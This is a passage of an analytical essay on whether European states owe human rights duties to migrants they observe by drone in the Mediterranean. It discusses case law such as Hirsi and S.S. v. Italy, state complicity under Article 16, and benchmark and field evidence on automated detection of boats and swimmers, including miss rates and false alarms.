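*Hirsi Jamaa and Others v. Italy* (2012) began in May 2009, when Italian ships stopped about 200 people in three boats south of Lampedusa. Italian crews took them aboard, sailed to Tripoli and handed them to the Libyan authorities without recording who they were. Twenty-four of them, from Somalia and Eritrea, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Italian government called the operation a rescue, but the court held that a state could not avoid jurisdiction by describing it that way. It found that Italy had jurisdiction because the applicants were under its "continuous and exclusive de jure and de facto control" from boarding to handover. The legal control came from the ships' Italian flag, and the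 factual control from their Italian military crews. The court also found that Italy had exposed the applicants to ill-treatment and had expelled them collectively.

These courts were interpreting different treaties, so the rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but they give governments opposite incentives. Under *Sale*, a government can carry people home on its own ships and gains no legal advantage under the Refugee Convention by keeping its distance, whereas under *Hirsi* keeping its distance brings a large legal advantage. This may partly explain why the US Coast Guard still takes migrants aboard its cutters while European states have moved towards aircraft. *Hirsi* remains good law for direct returns. According to Papachristodoulou, the court confirmed it in *M.A. and Z.R. v. Cyprus*, a case about people Cyprus had sent back to Lebanon by sea.

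The ruling in *Hirsi* depended on Italy having taken people aboard its ships, and a drone takes nobody aboard. Suppose a European coast guard's drone operator, sitting on shore, sees an overcrowded rubber boat 50 nautical miles north of Libya, in the Libyan search-and-rescue region. Nobody on the boat has called for help. The operator sends the position to the Libyan rescue centre, and a patrol boat arrives two hours later. Its crew takes everyone to a detention centre, where guards beat them. The patrol boat has a Libyan flag and a Libyan crew, so the European coast guard has neither of the two kinds of control that Italy had in 2009, although the passengers end up in Libya in both cases.

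The answer could differ if the operator worked for Frontex. The EU has not joined the European Convention, so the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a case against its border agency. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no jurisdiction clause, and Papachristodoulou argues that it binds the agency wherever the affected people are, though she concedes that its reach outside the EU is still unclear. Such claims go to the EU's courts in Luxembourg, where cases such as *FM v Frontex* are partly about the burden of proof.

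### From remote control to functional jurisdiction

Migration scholars were describing this kind of policy long before drones. The political scientist Aristide Zolberg used the term "remote control" for the American visa system of the 1920s, in which consuls in Europe decided who could board a ship to New York. Later writers applied the term to other ways of stopping people before they reach a border, including interception at sea. Papachristodoulou cites the sociologist David FitzGerald's argument that the formal rule of non-refoulement encourages such policies, because a state that must not send refugees back has a reason to prevent them from arriving.

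The law professors Violeta Moreno-Lax and Mariagiulia Giuffrè called the maritime version "contactless control", because the state relies on another country's pullbacks and its own officers never meet the passengers. *The Architecture of Functional Jurisdiction* (Moreno-Lax, 2020) is the most developed account of functional jurisdiction, a theory about the legal effect of this practice. Moreno-Lax was lead counsel for the applicants in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, which was then pending in Strasbourg, and the article is partly a defense of her clients' position.

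Moreno-Lax argues that jurisdiction arises whenever a state exercises public powers over people's situation, through a policy or an operation, at home or abroad. Control is "effective" when it determines how events unfold, even without physical contact. She proposes three ways of showing this and thinks any one is enough. The ability to help does not create jurisdiction, so a government that could relieve a distant famine owes the victims nothing under human rights law until it acts there.

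Papachristodoulou goes further. For her, jurisdiction begins when a state that has learned of people in distress has the power to affect their rights through its decisions, including a decision to do nothing. Cameras and drones matter because they supply the knowledge. These are the steps of the four tests, with the result for the drone operator:

| Test | Steps | The drone operator |
|---|---|---|
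| Impact (Moreno-Lax) | 1. Officials exercise a public power. 2. Their act directly affects people's rights, wherever those people are. 3. The officials knew or should have known that it would. | Probably met, if interception and detention were the predictable result of sending the position |
| Decisive influence (Moreno-Lax) | 1. Another country's force depends on the state's money, equipment or political backing. 2. That support shapes what the force does. 3. The force violates people's rights, with or without the state's direct involvement. | Arguable for Italy, which has supplied boats and training; weak for a state that only sends positions |
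| Operative involvement (Moreno-Lax) | 1. The state takes over a public function that normally belongs to another government. 2. That government agrees or acquiesces. 3. The violation happens while the state is performing the function. | Not met by one report; arguable if the operator's colleagues also choose the Libyan ship and direct it |
| Power to affect the outcome (Papachristodoulou) | 1. Authorities learn that people are in distress. 2. They have the power to affect what happens. 3. The effect on people's rights is direct and reasonably foreseeable. | Met once the operator recognises distress, even before sending anything |

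The impact test has some precedent, but most of it involves force. In *Andreou v. Turkey*, the Strasbourg court found jurisdiction over a woman whom Turkish forces had shot across a line they controlled. In another case, a Portuguese warship kept a Dutch vessel out of Portugal's waters without boarding it, and Portugal did not contest jurisdiction. A position report, by contrast, gives information to another crew, which decides what to do with it. Moreno-Lax's closest analogy is the *Norstar* case, in which the law of the sea tribunal held Italy responsible for the seizure of a Panamanian-flagged tanker, although Spain had carried it out at Italy's request. However, Panama was defending its ship's freedom of navigation, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Italy had jurisdiction over anyone's human rights.

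The court created the decisive-influence test for Transdniestria, a breakaway part of Moldova whose separatist government survived on Russian support. Moreno-Lax has good evidence for comparing Libya in 2017 with Transdniestria. Italy had given the Libyan coastguard ten patrol boats, and one of them, the *Ras Jadir*, made about half of all Libyan sorties between October 2017 and January 2018. Interceptions rose from 800 in 2015 to more than 19,000 in 2017. Still, Libya's forces did not depend on Italy for their existence in the way the separatist government depended on Russia, and Libyan commanders had interests of their own.

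Moreno-Lax's evidence of operative involvement is more surprising. An Italian warship in Tripoli harbour served as the Libyan navy's communications centre, and until at least the spring of 2018 the phone number on the Libyan coastguard's letterhead was the warship's. A judge in Catania concluded that Italy's navy was essentially coordinating Libyan rescue missions. The argument was strong for 2017 but is weaker now, because Libya registered its own search-and-rescue region in 2018 and has since received more boats, training and a coordination centre. European spending on Libya's ability to act alone therefore weakens the case under this test but strengthens it under another of hers, because a force that needs less direction may still owe its existence to outside money.

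Papachristodoulou supports her own test with *Furdík v. Slovakia*, about a climber who died in the mountains while waiting for rescuers. The Strasbourg court said that the duty to protect life covers emergency services once authorities know that someone is in danger. But the climber was in Slovakia, so his being within its jurisdiction was not in question. The case helps to show what a state must do for people it has to protect, but is of little help in deciding who those people are. Papachristodoulou warned that the court might reject her approach. In *Banković* (2001), about NATO's bombing of a television building in Belgrade, it had refused to treat everyone harmed by a state's act as being within that state's jurisdiction.

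### The 2013 shipwreck and the Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that hears complaints under the UN covenant, has come closest to adopting the theory, in a case about a fishing boat that took on water on 11 October 2013 after another boat had fired on it. The fishing boat was carrying more than 400 people, many of them Syrian refugees. It was in the Maltese search-and-rescue region, 113 kilometres from Lampedusa and 218 from Malta. A passenger called the Italian emergency number. More than 200 people died, about 60 of them children.

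According to the Italian government, Rome received the first call at 12.26 p.m. and informed Malta at 1 p.m. Malta accepted responsibility at once and confirmed it in writing at 2.35 p.m. Malta asked for the Italian navy ship *Libra*, which was about an hour away, but Rome refused. The relatives cited published recordings of phone calls in which the navy told the ship to move away so that Maltese patrol boats would not see it, because Malta might leave the rescue to Italy if they did. *Libra* received orders to help only at 5.07 p.m., after the boat had capsized.

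In *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Italy had violated the right to life, both by failing to show that it had acted with due diligence and by failing to investigate promptly. The majority found that "a special relationship of dependency" had arisen between Italy and the people on the boat, based on the distress call, the nearness of *Libra*, Rome's continuing involvement and Italy's duties under the rescue treaties. It reasoned that Italian decisions had directly affected the people on board in a reasonably foreseeable way, which put them within Italy's jurisdiction even though Malta had jurisdiction too.

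The Committee found against Italy only. The relatives had also filed a complaint against Malta, the state with the main responsibility for the rescue, but Dimitrova (2022) notes in *Rethinking 'Jurisdiction' in International Human Rights Law in Rescue Operations at Sea* that the Committee declared it inadmissible. Five members dissented from the finding against Italy. The Committee's decisions, called "views", also lack the binding force of a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

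One of the dissenters, Yuval Shany, is a leading theorist of functional jurisdiction. Moreno-Lax and Papachristodoulou both discuss his view that states owe duties where they have the potential to protect people and others can reasonably expect them to. In the shipwreck case, however, he and two colleagues wrote that actually taking control of people creates jurisdiction, but merely being able to do so does not. Papachristodoulou answers that a state has power over people even if it doesn't use it. That position is coherent, but it would leave few limits on the duty apart from foreseeability.

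The drone operator's case is harder than this one. The passengers made no call, no European warship was an hour away, and nobody promised to help. But the state is watching, owes duties under the rescue treaties and makes a decision with predictable effects. The Committee might accept that as enough for jurisdiction, because its general comment on the right to life, which interprets the covenant, extends jurisdiction to people whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. Galani's *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue* dates a state's human rights duties from the moment it receives a distress call. If those duties depend on a call, they would not cover people who are seen but have no phone.

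A UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, quoted by Papachristodoulou, took a broader view. The rapporteur thought that by building an extensive surveillance system in the Mediterranean, EU states had acquired enough functional control to owe an effective rescue system. This view comes closer than any ruling to basing duties on surveillance alone, but it is one expert's opinion.

### *S.S. and Others v. Italy*

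The Strasbourg court tested the theory on an incident that Moreno-Lax and her colleagues had chosen. Before dawn on 6 November 2017, a rubber boat carrying about 150 people began to sink 33 nautical miles north of Tripoli. The rescue coordination centre in Rome received the distress call and alerted all ships nearby. The Libyan vessel *Ras Jadir* and the charity ship *Sea-Watch 3* went to the scene. The applicants said that the *Ras Jadir*'s wash threw people into the water and its crew beat survivors with ropes. About 20 people died, *Sea-Watch 3* rescued 59, and the Libyan crew took 47 to Libya.

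*A Sound Legal Argument, but the Wrong Medium?* (Biondi, 2025) counts twelve applicants, while *ECtHR clears Italy of responsibility in 2017 Libya pullbacks and deaths* (Allinson) counts seventeen. Seventeen matches Sissy Katsoni's account in *The End of ‘Contactless Control’ or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), in which *Sea-Watch 3* picked up nine applicants directly and eight boarded the *Ras Jadir*. Six of those eight escaped to the charity's boats, and only two applicants were returned to Libya.

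In May 2025, the judges unanimously declared the application inadmissible because Italy had not had jurisdiction. The court published the decision on 12 June. The judges found that Italy's migration agreement with Libya, and the support provided under it, did not give Italy effective control over the area. John Jay College (2025) highlights this finding in its summary of the ruling. They also found that Italy did not control the people, because the Libyan crew had acted on its own and ignored requests from an Italian navy helicopter overhead.

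The applicants also relied on Rome's handling of the call. In an earlier case about a murder in Cyprus, the court had accepted that opening a criminal investigation can link a state to events outside its territory. The judges refused to extend this to rescue, holding that "the mere fact that the search and rescue procedure was initiated" by Rome could not bring the applicants within Italy's jurisdiction. They said a different ruling would amount to "dissuading States from acting on the basis of their international obligations" to rescue people.

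Allinson's title is misleading, because the European Court of Human Rights did not clear Italy. It never decided whether Italy had acted lawfully. In its summary of the case, *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025), the court stressed that the rules on sea rescue, refugees and state responsibility still applied, but that it had no authority to enforce them. Spijkerboer (2025), in *Disneyland Strasbourg*, argued that this was worse than saying nothing, because the decision created the kind of area outside the law that the judges had warned against. Moreno-Lax called Italy's policy an attempt to "outsource" abuses, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Seminal case on 'pullback' policy submitted by Professor Violeta Moreno-Lax*.

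How much the decision settles depends on what Rome did that morning, and accounts differ. Moreno-Lax cites a transcript of a phone call in which Rome apparently asked the Libyan officer to take command at the scene. Biondi, who thinks the case was a poor vehicle for a good argument, reads the facts as showing that Rome told everyone and left open who would act. He describes a stronger case from 10 May 2017, in which Rome allegedly put a Libyan ship in command while telling *Sea-Watch 3*, which had arrived first and was better equipped, to stand by. If that is what happened, Italian officials chose who would take the passengers and where they would end up. A future court could find jurisdiction on those facts without overruling *S.S.*

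The drone operator did less than Rome in 2017. Rome had spoken to the people on the boat, alerted ships and dealt directly with the Libyan command, and Italy had a helicopter at the scene. If all that was not enough, a single position report almost certainly isn't either. The operator's case would start to resemble Biondi's only if the coast guard also kept a closer rescue ship away.

The European Court of Human Rights does not always require physical custody to find jurisdiction. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, its Grand Chamber found that Russia had jurisdiction over people its attacks had hit in areas it did not hold. But those people were targets of a military campaign, and extending the ruling to a state that has only located a rubber boat would be a long step.

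### Objections to duties at a distance

Critics of functional jurisdiction fear that it puts no limit on the people to whom a state owes duties. If seeing people and being able to affect their fate is enough for jurisdiction, a state with good satellites might owe protection to people across much of the Mediterranean. Shany and his two fellow dissenters in the shipwreck case also worried that giving jurisdiction to every state able to help would blur the division of the sea into rescue regions. Aravind Ganesh, a law lecturer, takes a middle position in *A Kantian Critique of SS and Others v Italy* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). He largely defends the Strasbourg case law on jurisdiction, and notes that states owe their SOLAS rescue duties to one another, not to individuals. But he wants lawyers to rethink the law of the sea, and concludes that the judges erred in *S.S.* because a state that receives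 a distress signal acquires obligations to the caller personally.

Moreno-Lax can answer many of the critics' points. Her theory requires a state to have acted, so it excludes bystanders. The state's duties then depend on what it is doing. A surveillance flight may engage people's right to privacy but not their right to education. The Human Rights Committee likewise asks only for reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens. Opinio Juris' *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025) calls the choice between no duties and unlimited ones a false dichotomy. I'd add that the people under a drone's camera are usually easy to count, and that the operator's state has singled them out by sending their position to someone.

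These replies work less well for Papachristodoulou's version, in which ability plus knowledge is enough for jurisdiction. On the day Frontex staff watched 90 overcrowded boats, her test could have placed everyone aboard within the jurisdiction of each state that received the alerts. She can say that the duty is only to exercise due diligence, but courts would then have to decide what diligence requires of several states responding to 90 boats at once.

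The other main objection is that liability gives states a reason to stop looking. The Strasbourg judges feared this would happen with rescue centres, and Andreas Zimmermann, another dissenter in the shipwreck case, thought states might stay away from boats in distress to avoid creating a "relationship of dependency". Spijkerboer replies that this has already happened. After *Hirsi*, he writes, Italy did all it could to avoid intercepting or rescuing anyone itself. Moreno-Lax makes a similar point about governments moving their controls ever closer to refugees' countries of origin.

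Spijkerboer's reply is a good criticism of the judges' reasoning, but it partly supports their fear. If *Hirsi* drove Italy's ships away, a ruling that made surveillance legally risky could lead states to ground some aircraft too. I think the effect would be smaller, because governments lose little they value by withdrawing ships from a migration route but want surveillance for their own purposes, such as catching smugglers and counting arrivals. They would more likely keep watching and change what they record or share. A rule that made states liable for sending a boat's position only to Libyan forces, but not for seeing the boat or alerting everyone nearby, would reduce that risk.

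Papachristodoulou suggests that a state may sometimes have to refrain from increasing surveillance if the increase would push people onto more dangerous and less watched routes.

### Aiding another state's wrong

A state can also be responsible without having had jurisdiction over the victims. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), which courts widely treat as customary law, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act. A claimant has to establish the following:

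1. The other state committed an internationally wrongful act.
2. The aid contributed significantly to it, though it need not have been essential.
3. The assisting state knew the circumstances that made the act wrongful.
4. The act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

In the drone case, the first step rests on Libya's arbitrary detention and beatings, which violate the UN covenant and the Convention against Torture, both of which bind Libya. Libya did not breach non-refoulement in the ordinary sense, because it brought people to its own territory. The fourth step is easily met, since European states have accepted the same prohibitions and would clearly have jurisdiction over anyone they detained themselves.

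The second step is less certain. The position helped the patrol boat find the passengers, but other people abused them later, on land. A government would say that it only aided an interception. That argument is hard to sustain if detention regularly follows interception, but a claimant would still need to show that the patrol boat used the operator's report. As with the Falcon 01 sighting off Lampedusa, the crew may have had the position from another source.

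The main dispute is over what the state knew. The coast guard's knowledge as an institution matters more than that of the operator, who may know nothing about Libyan prisons. After years of UN reports, and after Strasbourg judges referred to the risk of torture and slavery in Libya, a European government could hardly plead ignorance of the general pattern. The question is whether that knowledge is specific enough. In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered whether Serbia had been complicit in the Srebrenica genocide. It found that Serbia had supplied the perpetrators with aid, but not that it had clearly known at the time that genocide was under way or about to take place. On that approach, knowing that a partner is violent is not enough. But abuse in Libyan detention recurs, and a state that has sent Libya hundreds of boat positions knows much more about the likely result of sending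 the next one than it did about the first.

Under the Commission's commentary, it also matters whether the state gave its aid with a view to facilitating the wrong, which seems to require intent. If so, a coast guard that sincerely wanted to prevent drownings would not be liable, however predictable the beatings were. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, and I think that is the better reading, because governments almost never help one another with the aim of torture. Even so, a court might be reluctant to condemn a report that the SAR Convention appears to require, and Frontex's argument about its duty to inform would matter most there. The court would have less reason for reluctance if the coast guard had told only Libya and ignored a closer ship.

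Moreno-Lax also relies on a stricter rule. When a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, such as the ban on torture, other states must not help maintain the situation and must cooperate to end it. Her argument addresses the whole arrangement between Italy and Libya, and it fits funding and equipment better than sharing a single set of coordinates.

In practice, victims have few places to invoke either rule. The Strasbourg court applies only the European Convention on Human Rights. States can sue each other, but none has an obvious interest in suing Italy over Libyan detention centres, and the International Court of Justice will not decide a case that requires it to first judge an absent state. Völkerrechtsblog's *Judging a Ghost* (2025) argues that Libya's absence also explains *S.S.*, because the judges could not assess Italy's complicity without assessing Libya's conduct.

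Spijkerboer suggests a complaint to the Human Rights Committee against Italy and Libya together. Both states accept such complaints, so the Committee could examine the beatings and the help in one case. The applicants in *S.S.* can't use this route, he notes, because a complaint to Strasbourg rules out one to the Committee. Other people returned by Libyan forces could use it if they can show who passed on their position. Papachristodoulou describes a complaint that already involves surveillance of this kind. In 2018 a Spanish aircraft on the EU's Operation Sophia spotted a migrant boat, and the Italian authorities, acting on the information, allegedly told the merchant ship *Nivin* to take the people it had rescued to Libya. The complaint against Italy was still pending when she wrote in 2024.

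## Controlled tests: what automatic detection finds and misses

The legal arguments about what a state knew start with a boat that its officials have already found. Finding a boat depends on sensors and sometimes on software. Researchers can test both by filming scenes in which they know the position of every boat and swimmer. These tests measure how many targets the system missed and how many of its alerts were false, figures that reports from real patrols rarely include.

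### From sensor to alert

A patrol aircraft often finds a boat by radar first. The radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works in the dark and covers far more sea than a camera. Rubber and wood return weaker echoes than steel, so a dinghy can disappear among the echoes from waves. Larger ships also broadcast their identity and position, so an echo with no matching broadcast is a reason to look closer.

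The operator then points a camera at the spot. A thermal camera records heat, which makes people and engines stand out against cool water at night. They stand out less in a warm summer sea, and little more than a swimmer's head is visible above the water. An optical camera gives more detail but needs light.

Whether software can then recognise a person depends largely on how many pixels the person covers. In *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, Ahmed and Pizarro (2025) set a minimum of 80 pixels for a person lying flat, who covers about half a square metre. From 250 metres up, a camera with a 73-degree lens covers a strip of sea about 370 metres wide, so the picture must be nearly 4,800 pixels wide to meet that minimum. Detection software often shrinks pictures to 640 pixels wide to save time, which leaves the person covering one or two pixels. Cutting the full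 picture into tiles and searching each one preserves the detail, but in their test it reduced the speed from seven pictures a second to fewer than one.

A rubber dinghy ten metres long and three metres wide covers about sixty times the area of a swimmer, so by the same arithmetic the camera could pick it out from roughly eight times as far away.

The software is usually an object detector, a program that locates and labels things in a picture. Developers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around every boat or swimmer. In a new picture, it draws its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A person sets the threshold above which a box becomes an alert. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A lower threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

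Contests mostly rank entries by average precision (AP), which combines recall and precision across all thresholds into a number between 0 and 1. An AP of 0.5 doesn't mean that the software finds half the people. The score also depends on how tightly the boxes must fit. Under the lenient version, AP50, a box counts if its overlap with the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover. The stricter version averages over tighter fits. A loose box that would be good enough for a rescue crew can therefore lower the score.

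### Swimmers on film

The best-known public test is SeaDronesSee, from the University of Tübingen. For *SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021), boats took more than twenty volunteers into open water, where drones filmed them from heights of 5 to 260 metres. About half the pictures were taken from below 50 metres. The labels cover swimmers, people on boats, life jackets and boats. The team cut each video into three parts and put one part in the training set and another in the test set, so the same swimmers and water appear in both. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform in another sea.

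Even so, the scores were modest. The SeaDronesSee organisers wrote on their 2023 contest page that the best AP was 36%, compared with more than 60% on a standard set of everyday photographs, and called the task "far from solved". Ahmed and Pizarro later used a small, older detector on an enlarged version of the data and reached an AP50 of 0.62. They scored between 0.42 and 0.47 on small objects with tiling, and their software reported many swimmers who weren't there.

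Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, set a harder test by keeping whole recordings out of the training data. Their footage came from MOBDrone, a collection of staged man-overboard videos, and the test images contained 835 labelled people. The best of three detectors found 38% of them in the original images. The researchers then simulated the long exposure a camera needs in poor light, which blurs anything that moves. On the blurred images, two conventional detectors found 22% and 30% of the people, and 51% and 31% of their alerts, respectively, were correct. Every detector scored close to zero on one of the five recordings.

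A third detector, built for a camera that records only changes in brightness, still found 37%. But the researchers had simulated its data from the unblurred video, so the longer exposure could not affect the result. All three were small programs that could run on a drone, and a larger program on shore would probably do better.

Low recall in single pictures also exaggerates the problem, because a drone films the same swimmer many times. Ten pictures would give an almost 99% chance of detection if each gave an independent 35% chance, but the chances aren't independent. A person who is too small or dark to detect in one frame is usually too small or dark in the next, which is probably why recall for a whole recording can be near zero.

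*MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) scored detection on video instead of single pictures and reported a search success rate of 100%. A swimmer counted as found if the software matched them in three of any five consecutive frames, even if it lost them afterwards. The sea test was one video with about a dozen swimmers. The false alarm rate, which the paper defines as wrong detections divided by frames, was 67.7%, so at 30 frames a second an operator would face about twenty false detections every second. A conventional detector with tiling also found everyone, with a false alarm rate of only 3.1%, but it handled about five frames a second. Xu and colleagues argue that in a rescue, avoiding misses matters more than avoiding false alarms, but this is right only as long as somebody can still check the alerts.

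### Darkness, and a dinghy full of people

Many migrant boats travel at night, and the closest public test of night detection at sea used thermal pictures from German, British and Dutch waters. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) report in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* that the winning entry reached an AP50 of 0.83 on 381 test pictures. The software had to find vessels and navigational objects such as buoys, not people, and small objects remained the main difficulty. The winning entry combined six detectors, took about 100 seconds per picture, and had used the test pictures, without their labels, in training. The organisers' simple detector processed about 32 pictures a second and scored 0.63, the more realistic figure for a live patrol.

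Ordinary colour cameras do far worse in the dark. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors, trained on photographs for land searches, in a simulated dim dusk with the light cut to about a twentieth. Recall fell to zero for all three. On 300 real night pictures from drones, only 2 of 759 people were found. A picture in which the software has missed everyone looks the same to the operator as a picture of empty sea. *AegisBench* set each alert threshold on clear pictures beforehand, as an agency would have to do before a mission. The result applies to a cheap drone with only a colour camera, but not directly to patrol aircraft, which also carry thermal cameras.

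Detectors that score well on benchmarks can also fail in a real search. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a test of one such detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people. The same paper lists a thermal system that found 38 of 42 people hidden under vegetation, with one false alert. That drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and covered six hectares in eight flights. Good results are possible if the drone flies low and slowly, but a patrol over thousands of square kilometres cannot do that.

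None of these tests involved sixty people in a rubber boat at night. Such a boat is larger and warmer than a lone swimmer, so detectors would probably find it more often than the swimmer scores suggest. But patrol aircraft often watch from kilometres away, at a slant, and over rougher water than volunteers can safely swim in, all of which make detection harder. If the boat sinks, the software has to find heads in dark water, the targets it detects worst.

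The contests have also moved away from the problem. The *2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2024) still included tracking from drones. *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) summarises the newest edition, which covers divers on sonar, underwater pictures and estimating a boat's own movement from its video.

### Field trials without miss rates

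Border agencies test their equipment in more realistic conditions but publish much less. Frontex (2026) reported that the two drones in its trial with the Italian Coast Guard flew up to 150 kilometres from their ship, and that one found a small inflatable in a staged rescue. It gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and a full evaluation was still to come. Frontex (2019) said its 2019 trial of an aerostat, a tethered balloon, on Samos was meant to assess capacity and cost efficiency. In a later notice, Frontex called the tests in Greece successful but gave no figures.

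In 2016 a manufacturer showed the US Coast Guard a camera system that detected a fast boat at 17.7 nautical miles, a life raft at 3.7 and a person in the water at 1.9, according to C4ISRNET's *Sentient demonstrates ViDAR for Coast Guard* (2016). These are the manufacturer's own highlights, and a single success at a given distance doesn't show how many attempts failed there. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Research and Development Center evaluates unmanned search and rescue capabilities* describes a February 2025 exercise off the Virgin Islands that included recovering a person from the water, but it gives no scores. In November 2026 the Coast Guard finished a season with six uncrewed boats on the Great Lakes, and it plans more tests in spring 2027, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026).

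The Pentagon published numbers for its pilot with ten small uncrewed boats, to which it may add up to fifty more for the Rio Grande and the Gulf of Mexico. In an average month the boats contributed to 452 detections, 350 arrests and 100 turn-backs, according to ENIKOS's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report. Arrests and turn-backs add up to 450, almost the same as the number of detections. Either nearly every alert led to an arrest or a turn-back, which would be remarkable, or the Pentagon counted only the alerts that did. In both cases, the figures don't show how many other boats got past.

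### What outsiders can infer about the Heron

In its 2019 call for tenders for large drones, Frontex asked for sensors that could read a ship's name from up to ten kilometres away and show how many people were on a dinghy, by day and by night. The drone's actual performance may differ. Liminal's *Asymmetric Visions*, an 11-minute animation, reconstructs moments when the Heron drone based in Malta had certainly detected a vessel, and uses them to derive minimum ranges for the drone's optical and non-optical sensors. It draws on tender documents, flight data, witness testimony, incident reports and images that Frontex released under freedom-of-information rules.

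Suppose that a released image shows a boat, and flight data show that the drone was 20 kilometres from it at the time. The camera's range is then at least 20 kilometres. It could be much longer, because the image does not show the maximum distance at which the camera works.

A minimum range is useful evidence against an agency that claims a boat was too far away for its drone to detect. It can't show that the camera was pointing at a particular boat, or that anyone was watching the video. The method also can't produce a miss rate, because it starts from confirmed detections and leaves out every boat the drone passed without detecting. Flight data have gaps because some aircraft working for Frontex have flown with their transponders off.

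### How much sea one flight can search

Search planners use a standard formula for the chance of finding a boat that is somewhere in a given area:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

A is the area, v the aircraft's speed and t the time it spends searching. W is the sweep width, which combines how far a sensor reaches with how reliable it is. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* defines it as the width of the strip inside which a sensor misses as many objects as it finds outside. A sensor that finds everything within 2 km on either side of the aircraft, and nothing beyond, has a sweep width of 4 km. So does one that finds half of the objects within 4 km on either side and none beyond.

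In each short interval the aircraft searches a small patch of sea, and the chance that the boat is in it is the patch's area divided by A. If the flight path is random with respect to the boat, the chance of missing the boat every time falls exponentially as the combined area of the patches grows.

If an aircraft with a sweep width of 4 km flies at 200 km/h for five hours over an area of 20,000 square kilometres, it searches 4 × 200 × 5 = 4,000 square kilometres, a fifth of the area. The probability of detection, P, is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. This is slightly less than a fifth because a random path crosses some water twice.

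Ten hours of searching would raise the chance of detection to 33%, and reaching 90% would take almost 58 hours. If darkness or waves cut the sweep width to 1 km, the five-hour flight would have a 5% chance. A flight that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody was there. A rough position from the passengers can help more than improving the camera. A phone call from the boat that narrowed the search to 1,000 square kilometres would raise the chance from 18% to 98% with the same aircraft and flight time.

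The formula is only as accurate as its value for W, which differs for every combination of sensor, target and weather. The U.S. Coast Guard Research and Development Center has measured W at sea by recording which people in the water were spotted by navy aircrews, and at what distance, but this is slow and expensive. According to Coast Guard slides, there is no adequate method yet for evaluating AI detection for search planning. Benchmark scores are not enough, because they are based on boxes in pictures and don't relate detections to distance flown.

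### When most alerts are false

If the software is also supposed to pick out boats in distress, most of its alerts may be false even when it is quite accurate, because distress is so rare among the sightings. Suppose it reviews 10,000 sightings, 50 of which show boats in distress, and it flags 90% of the distress cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That gives 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones (2% of 9,950), so only about 18% of the 244 alerts are real.

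A higher threshold makes the alerts more reliable and leaves more people without help. The table shows the example with three settings, all of them assumed:

| Threshold | Distress cases flagged | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Boats in distress missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 49 | 995 | 5% | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% | 5 |
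| High | 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 50 | 41% | 15 |

On the high setting, operators get 149 fewer false alerts than on the middle setting, but the system misses ten more boats, which would carry 500 people at fifty per boat.

Whether that trade is sensible depends on what happens after an alert. If an officer only has to look at a video for a minute, the low setting takes about 17 hours of work over 10,000 sightings. That is very little, given that Frontex's aircraft took nearly five months to make 7,900 detections in 2026, provided that the software raises one alert per boat and not one per frame. If each alert sent a ship, the low setting would be unworkable. An agency can use a low threshold for reviewing video and a higher one for sending ships, and it should be suspicious of any system that has only one threshold.

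The example may also be too pessimistic about the central Mediterranean. Frontex counted 195 rescue-related sightings in the first months of 2026, about 2.5% of its detections if the periods match. At that rate, a little over half of the alerts at the middle setting would be real. Among overloaded rubber boats alone, the share of real alerts would be higher. Base rates matter most when software sorts all traffic, including fishing boats and yachts.

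### Seeing a boat and judging distress

No published test supports the 90% in this example. The benchmarks label boats and swimmers, but none labels a boat as in distress. Software can learn the shape of a boat, but distress depends on how many people are aboard, how low the hull sits, whether the engine is running, how much fuel is left and what the weather will do in the next few hours. Some of this can't be seen from the air, and some shows only over time, as when a boat stops making headway and starts to drift.

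Developers would also need agreed labels, and officials disagree about when distress begins. If the labels followed the strictest view, that distress begins only once people are in the water, the software would fail to flag a crowded dinghy that was still afloat. It could still score well in testing, because the test labels would contain the same mistake. A tool that only counted passengers or flagged drifting hulls would be easier to test, and would leave an officer to judge whether people were in distress.

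The tests also only measure whether the system raises an alert. They can't show whether an operator who has dismissed 199 false alarms will open the next one, or will trust a screen with no alerts too much. Even a perfect detector wouldn't determine whether the operator then calls only the Libyan centre or every ship nearby. Researchers could study the first two questions by giving trained operators recorded patrols with known boats and known false alarms, and measuring what they open, dismiss and report.

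## Case reconstructions: single boats watched from the air in the Mediterranean

Researchers know where every swimmer was in a controlled test, but after a real interception or shipwreck, the best record of who saw the boat is usually video that an agency holds and seldom publishes. Journalists, activists and academics therefore reconstruct the event from other evidence, such as flight tracks, ship positions, distress calls, satellite images and survivors' memories.

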